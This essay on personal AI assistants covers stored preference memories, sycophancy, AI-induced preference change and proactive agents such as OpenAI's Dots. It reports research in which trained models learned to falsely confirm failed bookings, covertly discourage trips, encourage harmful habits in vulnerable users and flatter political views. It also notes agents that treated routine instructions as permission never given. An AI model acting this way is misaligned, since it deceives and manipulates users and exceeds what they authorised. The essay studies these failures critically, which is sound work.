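The researchers searched for items that made models fail, and on the first two sets they counted a failure if any one of three replies went wrong. They consider the rate for beliefs a rough guide to the risk in real use, but say that the rate for irrelevant memories partly reflects how hard the chosen items were. Swapping an item's memories for those of another item cut failures on irrelevant memories by a factor of between 2 and 12, so the particular memories caused most of them. Models that were good at using memories were not always good at ignoring them. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the items where a memory would help, but every item about beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first two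 sets, at 4% and 59%, but failed 23% of the items where a memory would help.

### Profiles that make an assistant more agreeable

The items about beliefs test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when the facts contradict them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied it with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

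The models answered with no background, with a student's actual conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
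| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had far more effect than the conversations it came from. A profile may concentrate a person's self-image into a few sentences and leave out everything that would balance it. The effect could also come from the prompt presented with the profile, which told the model to personalise its reply. A model can read a profile without becoming more agreeable, as GPT 5.1 did.

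Even an accurate preference model can cause this kind of error. Alice may well enjoy hearing that she was right to snap at a colleague, and Rob's notes may predict that correctly. But if she asks whether she was wrong, she presumably wants to know, so a model of what pleases her is a poor guide to what she wants.

### What expiry dates, sources and questions can fix

Expiry dates work well for notes about trips and deadlines, but less well for notes about tastes, because most tastes outlast any date a developer would choose. Suppose each of Alice's tastes has a 10% chance of changing in a year. A rule that deleted notes after a year would throw away nine correct notes for every wrong one, but a note kept for three years would have only a 73% chance of still being right.

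A better approach is to use the age of a note to decide when to ask again. If acting on an outdated note is 20 times as bad for Alice as being interrupted by a question, Rob should ask once the chance of a change exceeds 5%, which takes about six months. Rob has to estimate how fast her tastes change, but a rough estimate is enough to distinguish last week's note from one written three years ago. The threshold depends on the stakes, so Rob could use an old note to suggest a restaurant but still check with Alice before paying for a week's stay.

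Recording where each belief came from helps keep a system from storing a passing remark as a trait or later treating its own inference as evidence. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends that every entry show its source conversation and dates, and that users see what they said separately from what the system concluded. When Chen and colleagues told models which proposals the user had accepted, one model's score on the paired cases rose from 9% to 34% and another's from 7% to 41%, though a third model's score stayed near zero. They also built an add-on that records whether the user accepted each proposal and checks that record before any important action. It improved results in every configuration they tested.

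A stored memory may cite a source that doesn't support it. Liu and Zhao examined 400 stored memories and found that the cited passages were insufficient to support nearly half of them. They found support in the earlier history for about 60% of those, which left roughly a fifth of all the memories unsupported. They then asked three models to screen the memories before storage. Depending on the model and method, the screening let through 59–90% of the unsupported ones. Asking for more detailed checks made two of the models reject most of the valid memories as well.

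To keep an assistant from applying preferences in the wrong setting, a developer can show it only the memories that resemble the current question. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a strict filter of this kind cut failures from irrelevant memories from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But it also removed nearly all the useful memories, so failures on items that needed one rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the memories cut failures from irrelevant memories only to 31%, but it raised failures on items that needed a memory only from 19% to 27%. It hardly affected sycophancy.

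### Whether an editable profile makes an assistant answerable

If Alice looks at her profile, she can correct any error she finds, whatever kind of drift caused it. Rob's goal changes when she edits the note, so this also seems to satisfy the answerability test. But figures on how many users look at their profiles are scarce. The nearest evidence is indirect, and it suggests that many don't. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), a study of 40 users, 30 had not noticed ChatGPT adding memories, although all 40 wanted more control over them. Dash and colleagues found that 55 of 80 people had never asked for a memory update. Neither study counted visits to a profile page, and both predate the 2026 summary, which may be easier to read than a list. *What should AI forget?* (2026), reviewing other research, reports that users often have an incomplete idea of what an assistant remembers and are surprised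 when they find out.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out that people who can view a memory store see only its current contents, not what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. Alice could read "prefers large hotels" without realising that it rests on one booking.

An editable profile, like the thermostat's dial, works only when somebody uses it, and Alice, unlike the householder, may not know it exists. The option to edit therefore doesn't by itself make Rob answerable. Ordinary conversation is a more useful way to correct him, and OpenAI says that users can tell ChatGPT when something it remembers is wrong or out of date. If Alice complains about a booking and her complaint reliably changes the stored note, Rob is answerable for that error even if she never opens a settings page.

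Alice can correct an error in conversation only if she notices it, and she is unlikely to notice that a wrong note keeps small hotels off her lists. She might find the note in her profile, but a summary may leave it out. Rob could mention the note when it affects a choice: "I left out two small hotels because of a complaint you made in 2024. Should I still do that?" Alice can answer without reading the rest of her profile, and her answer gives Rob a dated statement in her own words to replace the inference.

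## When acting on inferred preferences changes the person's preferences

Rob can check an old note by asking Alice about it only if his earlier actions haven't shaped her answer. Suppose the note "prefers large hotels" was wrong when Rob wrote it, and he then kept small hotels off her lists for three years. Alice got used to big lobbies, late check-in and loyalty points. When Rob asks whether she prefers large hotels, she truthfully says yes. The note is now accurate because Rob changed her preference by acting on it.

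This is *induced preference change*, in which the system's actions change what the person wants. It poses a difficulty for the argument for "own goals", because the third and fourth premises depend on a gap between the model and the principal's current wishes, which no longer exists here. If an experimenter compared Rob's bookings with what Alice now says she wants, Rob would pass, even though the wrong note came before her wish.

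### How a cheap taste can score higher

Rob changed Alice's taste by accident. But a system scored on how well it satisfies preferences can also raise its score by changing them, since some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

Suppose Alice has two trips coming up, and Rob's score is the sum of her ratings out of 10. She likes small independent hotels, but good ones are scarce, and the best Rob can find would get a 6. Chain hotels are easy to find, but she would give one a 4 today. A first stay with a free upgrade would change her tastes, and she would then give chains a 9 and small hotels a 3.

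| How the stays are rated | Two small hotels | Two chain hotels |
|---|---|---|
| By her taste at the time of each stay | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| By the taste she began with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| By a taste for chains | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

Steering her toward chains scores 13 and serving her original taste scores 12, even though the chain stays are worth a third less by that taste. Rob can find this plan by comparing pairs of bookings and picking the pair with the highest total, without any concept of manipulation.

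For a single trip, the small hotel would score 6 and the chain 4. Over many trips, steering has the higher expected score even if it seldom works. Suppose the first chain stay makes Alice prefer chains with probability *p*, and Rob goes back to small hotels if it doesn't. Over ten trips, steering has an expected score of 4 + 9 × (9*p* + 6(1 − *p*)) = 58 + 27*p*, while small hotels throughout score 60. Steering is better once *p* is above 2/27, or about 7%.

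A system can also become more accurate by making people more predictable. If Alice chooses small hotels 60% of the time and chains otherwise, a system that has to guess her choice can be right at most 60% of the time. If it gets her into the habit of choosing chains 95% of the time, it can raise its accuracy to 95%, even though it understands her no better.

### Rewards that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the general problem. In an assistance game, the game draws the human's reward parameters θ once, at the start. In their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, θ can change at every step. It stands for the person's whole "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her beliefs and emotions. It enters the model in two places:

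- The reward R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) depends on θ, so the same chain hotel can be worth 4 to Alice in one cognitive state and 9 in another.
- The transition rule T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so one action can change both.

The researchers count a policy as influencing the person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she will pass through, compared with a policy of doing nothing. A scoring rule creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that maximises the score influences her.

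In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. If the system is scored by Bob's reaction at the time, the first showing scores −100, the second brings the total to zero, and the third makes it positive. The original Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he becomes a believer, but the converted Bob wants it always to do so, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the researchers call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

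They also prove a general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises reactions at the time has an incentive to cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Alice's hotels meet this condition, since 9 is higher than 6.

This seems to be a reason to use systems that look only one step ahead. They can't plan a long series of steps to change someone's preferences, and they have no time to make up for an unpopular first step. But they also ignore later harm. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a one-step system always chooses it, while a system that looks further ahead may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that look further ahead.

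### Which version of the person should count

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight standards for deciding which of a person's preferences should count when an AI can change them. It finds that each standard either rewards influence the person might well object to or forbids the AI from doing almost anything.

| Standard | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Current preferences, added up over time | Rewards changing Alice's taste (13 against 12) |
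| Current preferences, one step at a time | Still picks clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Final preferences | Ignores every earlier objection (18 against 12) |
| Initial preferences | Locks her into what she wanted at the start |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Current preferences, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves nothing to do |
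| One privileged set, such as her preferences on reflection | Somebody has to decide what these are |
| Only what no possible version of her would object to | Often leaves nothing to do |

Judging a system by Alice's initial preferences holds it to her first answers even if she later changes her mind, though this standard seems safest because the system gains nothing by changing how she evaluates its actions. In one of the researchers' examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

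Scoring by a person's initial preferences can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life, and he will become someone who hates it. The same problem arises if the assistant uses the preferences he would have after long reflection. If he would still choose poetry, satisfying that choice turns him into someone who rejects it.

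The last standard in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Suppose that without Rob, Alice would book small hotels that she rates 5 but would rate 3 if she came to love chains. Rob's better small hotels pass, because she rates them 6 now and would still rate them 3 if she loved chains. Steering her toward chains fails, because she now rates them only 4. The standard gets this case right, but it is fragile, because a preference Alice may never have can rule out a policy. If the better small hotels had shared bathrooms, for example, an Alice who loved chains could rate them below 3, and they would fail. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

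### Evidence from simulated users

An early demonstration, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever is convenient, given what the system shows them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, while one that considered only the next click scored 5.71. Judged by users' initial preferences, the same recommendations scored −0.08 and 1.99. The long-term recommender had pushed users towards tastes that made their choices less random. When the researchers also rewarded it for suiting users' initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, engagement fell to 5.28 but the score by initial preferences rose to 6.21.

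The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. It therefore shows that training can find a manipulative strategy, but not how often real platforms offer the opportunity for one.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved the question to language models. They started with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. It held conversations with simulated users, other language models gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down those users would give, and the researchers retrained it on the results over several rounds. There were four settings:

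- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good time at first and gave better ratings.
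- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

Not every therapy client would realistically reward such answers, so the researchers made only 2% of the clients vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise these clients from cues in their background and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

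The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model began discouraging the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user may never suspect that the assistant talked her out of a trip because its tool had failed, whereas she can eventually discover a false confirmation.

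Much of this behavior games feedback without changing preferences. A user who believes a false confirmation still wants the trip. The advice setting and the discouraged trips are closer to preference change, because the model altered what users decided to do. The study had no real users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because harmful choices turn out well in it. But they found the same pattern in other models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Five months after they published, OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o showed that real users' ratings could push a commercial product in a similar direction.

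### Evidence from people

The best evidence that a ranking algorithm can change people's opinions comes from a 2023 experiment on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people took part (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved opinions to the right among people who had been using the chronological one. For example, these users were more likely to prioritise Republican policy issues and to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to the University of St.Gallen. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on which party people identified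 with.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This may explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which turned the algorithm off, found no change in political attitudes. It also matters for remedies, because people's opinions did not revert when they stopped using the algorithmic feed. The experiment doesn't show that the algorithm moved opinions *because* doing so raised engagement, since the two effects could have separate causes.

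With AI assistants, the clearest change so far is in whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics but fell by 1.2 among those assigned impersonal topics, so daily chatbot use alone doesn't explain the shift.

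In two shorter experiments by the same researchers, people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to the stranger. The difference also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. All these figures are stated preferences, and the researchers did not track whom people turned to in their daily lives.

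A trial at Google DeepMind suggests that personalisation adds little to the changes in people's attitudes as they use a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile drawn from a survey. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent as the days passed, at about the same rate in all three groups. Comfort with asking other people for advice fell in the first two groups but not in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that starts with a profile of someone seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. Every group used a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the fall the chatbots caused.

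How an assistant responds to a person may affect their preferences more than what it remembers about them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the finding in its title on a three-week study. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) found in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* that 1,000 participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and rated them more trustworthy and persuasive. An assistant trained on ratings could therefore learn to agree with Alice first, and would then have more influence over her when it suggested something new.

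The influence can reach people who don't use the assistant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a social network in which 60% of users let a biased AI rewrite their messages. The average opinion across the whole network moved towards the AI's bias, most strongly when opinion had been almost evenly split and the bias favoured the minority.

These studies show that feeds and assistants change what people think and want. The simulations show that training a system on user satisfaction can lead it to cause such changes when they raise satisfaction. Nobody has yet shown both in one deployed assistant, which would require a record of users' preferences before and after they used it, and evidence that the training rewarded the change.

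### Scoring advice by what happens if she takes it

An adviser scored on results has a reason to get its advice accepted, and can be expected to distort its account of costs and risks to do so. To remove this incentive to manipulate, Drexler suggests scoring advice only on the result it would have *if accepted*.

Suppose Rob recommends a hotel worth 8 to Alice, who would otherwise book one worth 5. She accepts half the time if Rob describes the recommended hotel honestly and 90% of the time if Rob exaggerates.

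| Rob's score | Honest description | Exaggerated description |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 |
| Result if she accepts | 8 | 8 |

Under the second rule, the probability that she accepts is not part of the calculation, so Rob gains nothing by raising it. But the rule doesn't penalize exaggeration, so a developer still has to discourage it in other ways.

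The score should estimate what would happen if this particular client took the advice, not the average result among people who took it, because the message affects who takes the advice. Suppose half of travellers rate every hotel 9 and the other half would rate this one 5. If everyone accepts a plain message, the average rating is 7. If a message appeals only to the easily pleased half, the average is 9, though the hotel is the same.

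The rule also doesn't remove Rob's first incentive. Suppose Rob offers Alice both travel plans, small hotels and chains, and describes them honestly. If the score is the sum of her later ratings, the chain plan still scores 13 if she accepts it, and the small-hotel plan scores 12. Drexler's rule stops Rob from gaining by manipulating her *choice*, but it doesn't specify which of her tastes to use in scoring the outcome. Drexler's menu of options helps, since Rob can list "you will probably come to prefer chains" among the consequences and let her decide whether she wants that.

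Drexler cautions that if developers' success depends on demand for their systems' advice, the most appealing advice will win, and it will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. Two companies could train their advisers by his rule, yet one adviser might happen to oversell a little. If customers prefer it, that company grows and others copy its product. The market then rewards persuasion even though the training did not. This can happen before any company has a commercial reason to steer people towards particular purchases. Drexler expects that effective countermeasures will need AI that communicates with large audiences.

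### Information, reminders and pressure

Forbidding all influence would make an assistant useless. If Rob tells Alice that her favourite small hotel has closed its restaurant, she may stop wanting to stay there. If Rob reminds her that she planned to spend less this year, she may choose a cheaper room. Both seem legitimate because she can check the fact or abandon the plan. It seems illegitimate for Rob to hide hotels from her, invent a problem with a trip, or wait until she is tired to suggest an expensive room, and these tactics depend on her not noticing.

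Carroll and colleagues give an example that mixes the two. A woman, also called Alice, has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. If the assistant reminds her of the earlier request, it is mildly influencing her in support of a plan she made herself. But suppose its training rewarded her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but sincerely content, and she endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start.

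One possible test is whether the influence would still work if Alice knew exactly how it worked. This rules out the invented problem with the trip, but it may not rule out the free upgrade, which can win over a guest who knows what it is for. True information can also mislead. For example, Rob could send Alice genuine reviews but include every bad one of a small hotel and no bad ones of a chain.

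Nobody has drawn an agreed line, partly because the same mathematics can describe both influence that looks harmful and influence that looks benign, as Carroll and colleagues point out. If the system coaxes Bob into exercise that he hates at first and later loves, the rewards could be the same as for conspiracy theories, yet many people would approve. No rule based only on rewards and probabilities can separate the two cases. Bob's approval afterwards can't settle it, because the influence may have produced the approval. Requiring him to approve the new preferences beforehand would rule out much of education and therapy, which people often seek because they hope to change. Measuring influence also requires a guess at how he would have developed without the system. The 2022 simulations used random recommendations as that baseline, but a random list of hotels would also influence Alice.

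Developers can still prohibit the clear cases, such as lying and singling out gullible users, without settling the rest. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes. That is less reassuring about an assistant trained on ratings, because training selects it for how highly users rate it afterwards, and a friend who talks Alice into chain hotels was not selected that way.

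## Assistants that act without being asked

Rob can shape Alice's tastes just by choosing what to show her when she asks for help. A *proactive assistant* infers what a person needs and starts tasks without being asked, as Rob did when it found a conference invitation in Alice's mail and booked a room.

An assistant that acts without being asked works in a loop. It watches a source such as Alice's mail, calendar or phone screen, and uses what it sees and its preference model to estimate whether she needs anything. Then it acts, asks her or stays silent, and goes back to watching. It should usually stay silent, since most emails call for nothing. Alice's reaction is evidence for later rounds. A lack of reaction is harder to interpret, and Chen and colleagues found that some assistants carried out proposals that users had ignored.

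### Act, ask or stay silent

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz analysed when a program should act without being asked. His example, LookOut, read a person's email, estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting, and could then do nothing, offer help or open the calendar without asking. The best option depends on how likely the person is to have that goal and how bad a mistake would be for them.

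Suppose a room is worth 10 to Alice if she wants one. An unwanted booking loses her 40, counting the cancellation fee and the time on the phone, and answering a question takes attention she values at 1. Let *p* be the probability that she wants the room.

- Staying silent is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 10*p* − 1, because she says yes only if she wants the room, but the question interrupts her either way.
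- Acting is worth 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 40.

Asking is better than staying silent when *p* is above 0.1. Acting is better than asking only when 50*p* − 40 is more than 10*p* − 1, which means *p* has to be above 0.975. Rob should therefore ask when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.975. If Rob couldn't ask, it should act whenever *p* was above 0.8. At 0.85, for instance, it would make a booking worth 2.5 on average, while asking would have been worth 7.5.

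With benefit *b*, loss *l* and interruption cost *c*, Rob should ask when the probability that Alice would say yes is above *c*/*b*, and act without asking when it is above 1 − *c*/*l*, provided the first threshold is lower than the second. The benefit doesn't affect the threshold for acting, because Alice also gets it if Rob asks and she says yes, so a hotel she would enjoy more gives him no more reason to skip the question.

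| Situation | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary booking (benefit 10, loss 40, interruption 1) | 10% | 97.5% |
| Nearly free cancellation (loss 4) | 10% | 75% |
| A week's stay with no refund (loss 400) | 10% | 99.75% |
| Alice is giving a talk (interruption 5) | 50% | 87.5% |

In the last row, Rob becomes readier to spend Alice's money because she is busy, which she would hardly want. Usually he should wait until the talk is over and ask then, and Horvitz's principles tell designers to time help around a person's attention. Waiting fails when there is a deadline. If there is a 20% chance that the last room will be taken before she replies, asking is worth only 8*p* − 1, and Rob should act once *p* is above about 0.93.

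These thresholds assume that Rob's probabilities are right. If Rob is 98% sure that Alice wants each booking in a group, but she wants only 90% of them, it will act, and each booking will be worth 5 on average, whereas asking would have been worth 8. The other numbers are estimates too. If Rob thinks an unwanted booking would lose her 10 instead of 40, its threshold for acting falls from 97.5% to 90%. All of these figures come from the preference model, so an error in the model can also stop Rob from asking the question that would have exposed it.

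The rule also goes wrong if Rob applies it to each question separately. If Rob spots 50 possible needs a day, each with a 12% chance of being real, the rule has it ask about all of them, and Alice will say no about 44 times. Long before the last question, the burden of each interruption will exceed the 1 that the rule assumes. One remedy is to collect the suggestions into a single message that she can read when she likes.

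### What the products do

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, delivers personalised research to users each day without needing a request each time. Users had to set up OpenAI's earlier Tasks feature by hand, and VentureBeat described Pulse as an attempt to automate more of the work. A wrong guess about what a user wants to read wastes only a little of their time, so Pulse can guess often.

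OpenAI's Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, can do much more damage with a bad guess because they act on it. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI says they can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports, so a dot could do Rob's job.

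OpenAI describes a dot's goals as coming both from the user's instructions and from what the dot learns about the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) tells users that they give dots goals and define what dots can do on their own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced a wider release on 2 December 2026, says that dots also learn what matters to people and "find ways to help before you ask". In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), who had been sceptical of such agents, describes setting up a dot on her phone and giving it no further input. It began notifying her of things it had noticed, some of which amazed her.

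OpenAI's household examples mix the two sources. A dot that watches for apartments within someone's budget is probably working on a search the person already cares about. A dot that catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal has found the task itself. In another example, without being asked, the dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only after the user approves.

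Of the five household examples, only the refund mentions approval. A dot may also spot a clash at a volunteer event and "help rearrange shifts", which could mean anything from drafting a new rota to writing to the volunteers. A model of the organiser's preferences doesn't include what the volunteers want.

Agents can also start work for reasons other than an inferred need. ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product, can run a task once, on a schedule, when some event occurs, or while monitoring for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. The user chooses the task but isn't present when it runs. Gizmodo reported on code that seemed to point to a "Proactivity" feature for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. With this feature, Codex would create its own follow-up tasks after finishing the one it was given.

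Follow-up tasks can end up far from the original request. Suppose Alice asks her assistant, Rob, for a hotel. Rob books it, then reserves a table nearby, then joins the restaurant's loyalty scheme for her, and so on. If each step has a 95% chance of being something she wants, given that she wanted the one before, the chance that she still wants the tenth is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Rob may not notice the drift if it compares each step only with the previous one. An instruction from Alice halfway through would bring the work back to something she had chosen.

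Approval rules put some limits on this. ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval, and Ortiz reports that a new activity view will let people monitor, stop or redirect what their dots are doing in the background. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that his dot began with little beyond its own virtual computer and asked for permission to use other accounts and tools as his tasks required them. He found the requests well paced and not annoying.

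Voorhees noticed that Dots and a rival, Meta's Muse, differ in how they connect to a person's computers. His dot could connect to only one Mac at a time, and he had to authorise each Mac from that machine. A Muse can join Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices in a private network, as its own member. Voorhees wanted the same for Dots because he keeps scripts running on several computers. That is a reasonable wish for someone with his skills, though the awkward arrangement did make him decide separately whether to give his dot access to each computer.

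### How well models anticipate needs

An assistant can't apply Horvitz's rule well unless it can tell what people need, and several benchmarks from 2026 measure parts of this ability. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi et al., 2026) tests whether models pick up needs that a user implies in conversation. In its 198 dialogues, a simulated user gradually reveals relevant details. At 624 points, a judge scores the model's reply against a standard that another program set before the model replied. The model sees only the conversation, not the standard.

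Some of these points come early and depend on a single detail. Others come midway, when the model has to combine several details, or after the user has signalled that the job is done. In one dialogue, a user who has been preparing an event installation signs off by mentioning that the car still needs loading. One model wishes the user a safe drive, while another suggests packing the car in reverse order so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first.

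Models were bad at this last kind of help. The best of the 16, GPT-5.5, passed 37.2% of the late tests, which came after a finished task, and 14 models passed fewer than 20%. Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9% of the early tests, more than any other model, but only 17.0% of the late ones. The average correlation with scores on six standard benchmarks was 0.80 for the early tests and 0.86 for the middle tests, but only 0.51 for the late tests. Harfi and colleagues suspect that differences between models on the late tests partly reflect their dispositions as well as their abilities.

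The researchers also let a model see the standard for late help while it wrote. Human raters preferred these replies to the model's ordinary ones in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. Harfi and colleagues take this as evidence that people want such help and don't find it overbearing. That seems right for advice about loading a car, which anyone can ignore, but the result is weak evidence of whether people would want the assistant to act on their behalf.

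*π-BENCH* (2026) tests agents that do work as well as talk. It has 100 tasks, 20 for each of five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a pharmacist, a law trainee and a financier. Every task starts with a short request that leaves out requirements the user cares about, such as a file format they settled on in an earlier session. The agent can meet a hidden requirement unprompted or ask a question that brings it out. Otherwise the user eventually supplies it. The *proactivity* score is the share of hidden requirements that the agent met or asked about:

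proactivity = (met unprompted + asked about) / all hidden requirements

If a task has five hidden requirements, and the agent meets two, asks about one and leaves the user to explain the other two, it scores 60%. A separate *completeness* score is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies.

On average, the leading models had similar scores for proactivity and completeness. GPT-5.4 got 67.0% for proactivity and 65.6% for completeness, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.5% and 67.6%. The two scores could differ much more for individual users. With the researcher, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 66.9% for completeness, about the same as GPT-5.4's 66.4%, but its proactivity was 29.0%, compared with 46.0% for GPT-5.4. The researcher therefore had to supply 71% of the unstated requirements when working with DeepSeek's model. With the financier, GPT-5.4 scored 78.1% for proactivity but 61.2% for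 completeness.

In these tasks, an agent that waited for people to explain what they wanted could produce equally good work, which bears on the old complaint that a system wastes its abilities if it acts only on explicit direction. People had to spend effort explaining, which is a real loss but a smaller one. The result depends on a patient simulated user who always supplies the missing information in the end. A real user might give up or never realise that anything was missing.

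The proactivity score gives equal credit for acting on a guess and for asking, so it can't show whether an agent asks when it should, and a wrong guess scores no worse than passively waiting. ProactBench scores only the moments when the assistant has something useful to add. To test Horvitz's choice, a benchmark would need plenty of cases where the assistant should keep quiet, and a much heavier penalty for an unwanted booking than for a needless question (40 versus 1, using Alice's figures).

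*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering the whole process, in which an agent has to work out what someone has been doing, predict what they will want next, and carry it out. Its benchmark contains 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions, such as taps and swipes, in 52 phone apps. A typical intention is to order a latte without ice through a delivery app. The real data come from 90 people whose phones logged their actions over two months in 2024 and who wrote short statements of what they were trying to do. Language models generated further users and intentions.

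Training several small models on this data raised their accuracy at working out past intentions by 32 points, but their accuracy at predicting the next one by only 10.25 points. The models predict the next intention from the person's earlier intentions, the time and a profile. A system trained this way learns what people usually do next, which isn't always what they want, as with Alice's browsing of the palace hotel. In the design by Yan and colleagues, the agent carries out only intentions that the user has confirmed, so Alice could decline.

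### Wanting something and allowing it

So far *p* has stood for the chance that Alice wants the result, which is separate from whether Rob may bring it about. An *inferred wish* is a prediction about what she wants, and an *inferred permission* is a conclusion that she has authorised an action when she hasn't said so. Alice may want to move a dental appointment without having authorised Rob to speak to the dentist for her. Conversely, she may have given Rob a card with a €300 limit, which allows it to book a €250 room that she would hate.

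Vague instructions make it easy to confuse what a person wants with what she has allowed. If Alice writes "sort out my trip" to her assistant Rob, he learns something about what she wants. Buying a train ticket, cancelling a meeting that clashes and sending her passport number to the hotel would all help. If Rob assumes that he may do whatever helps, he can treat her message as permission for almost anything, and for more as he gets better at planning. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission that nobody had given them.

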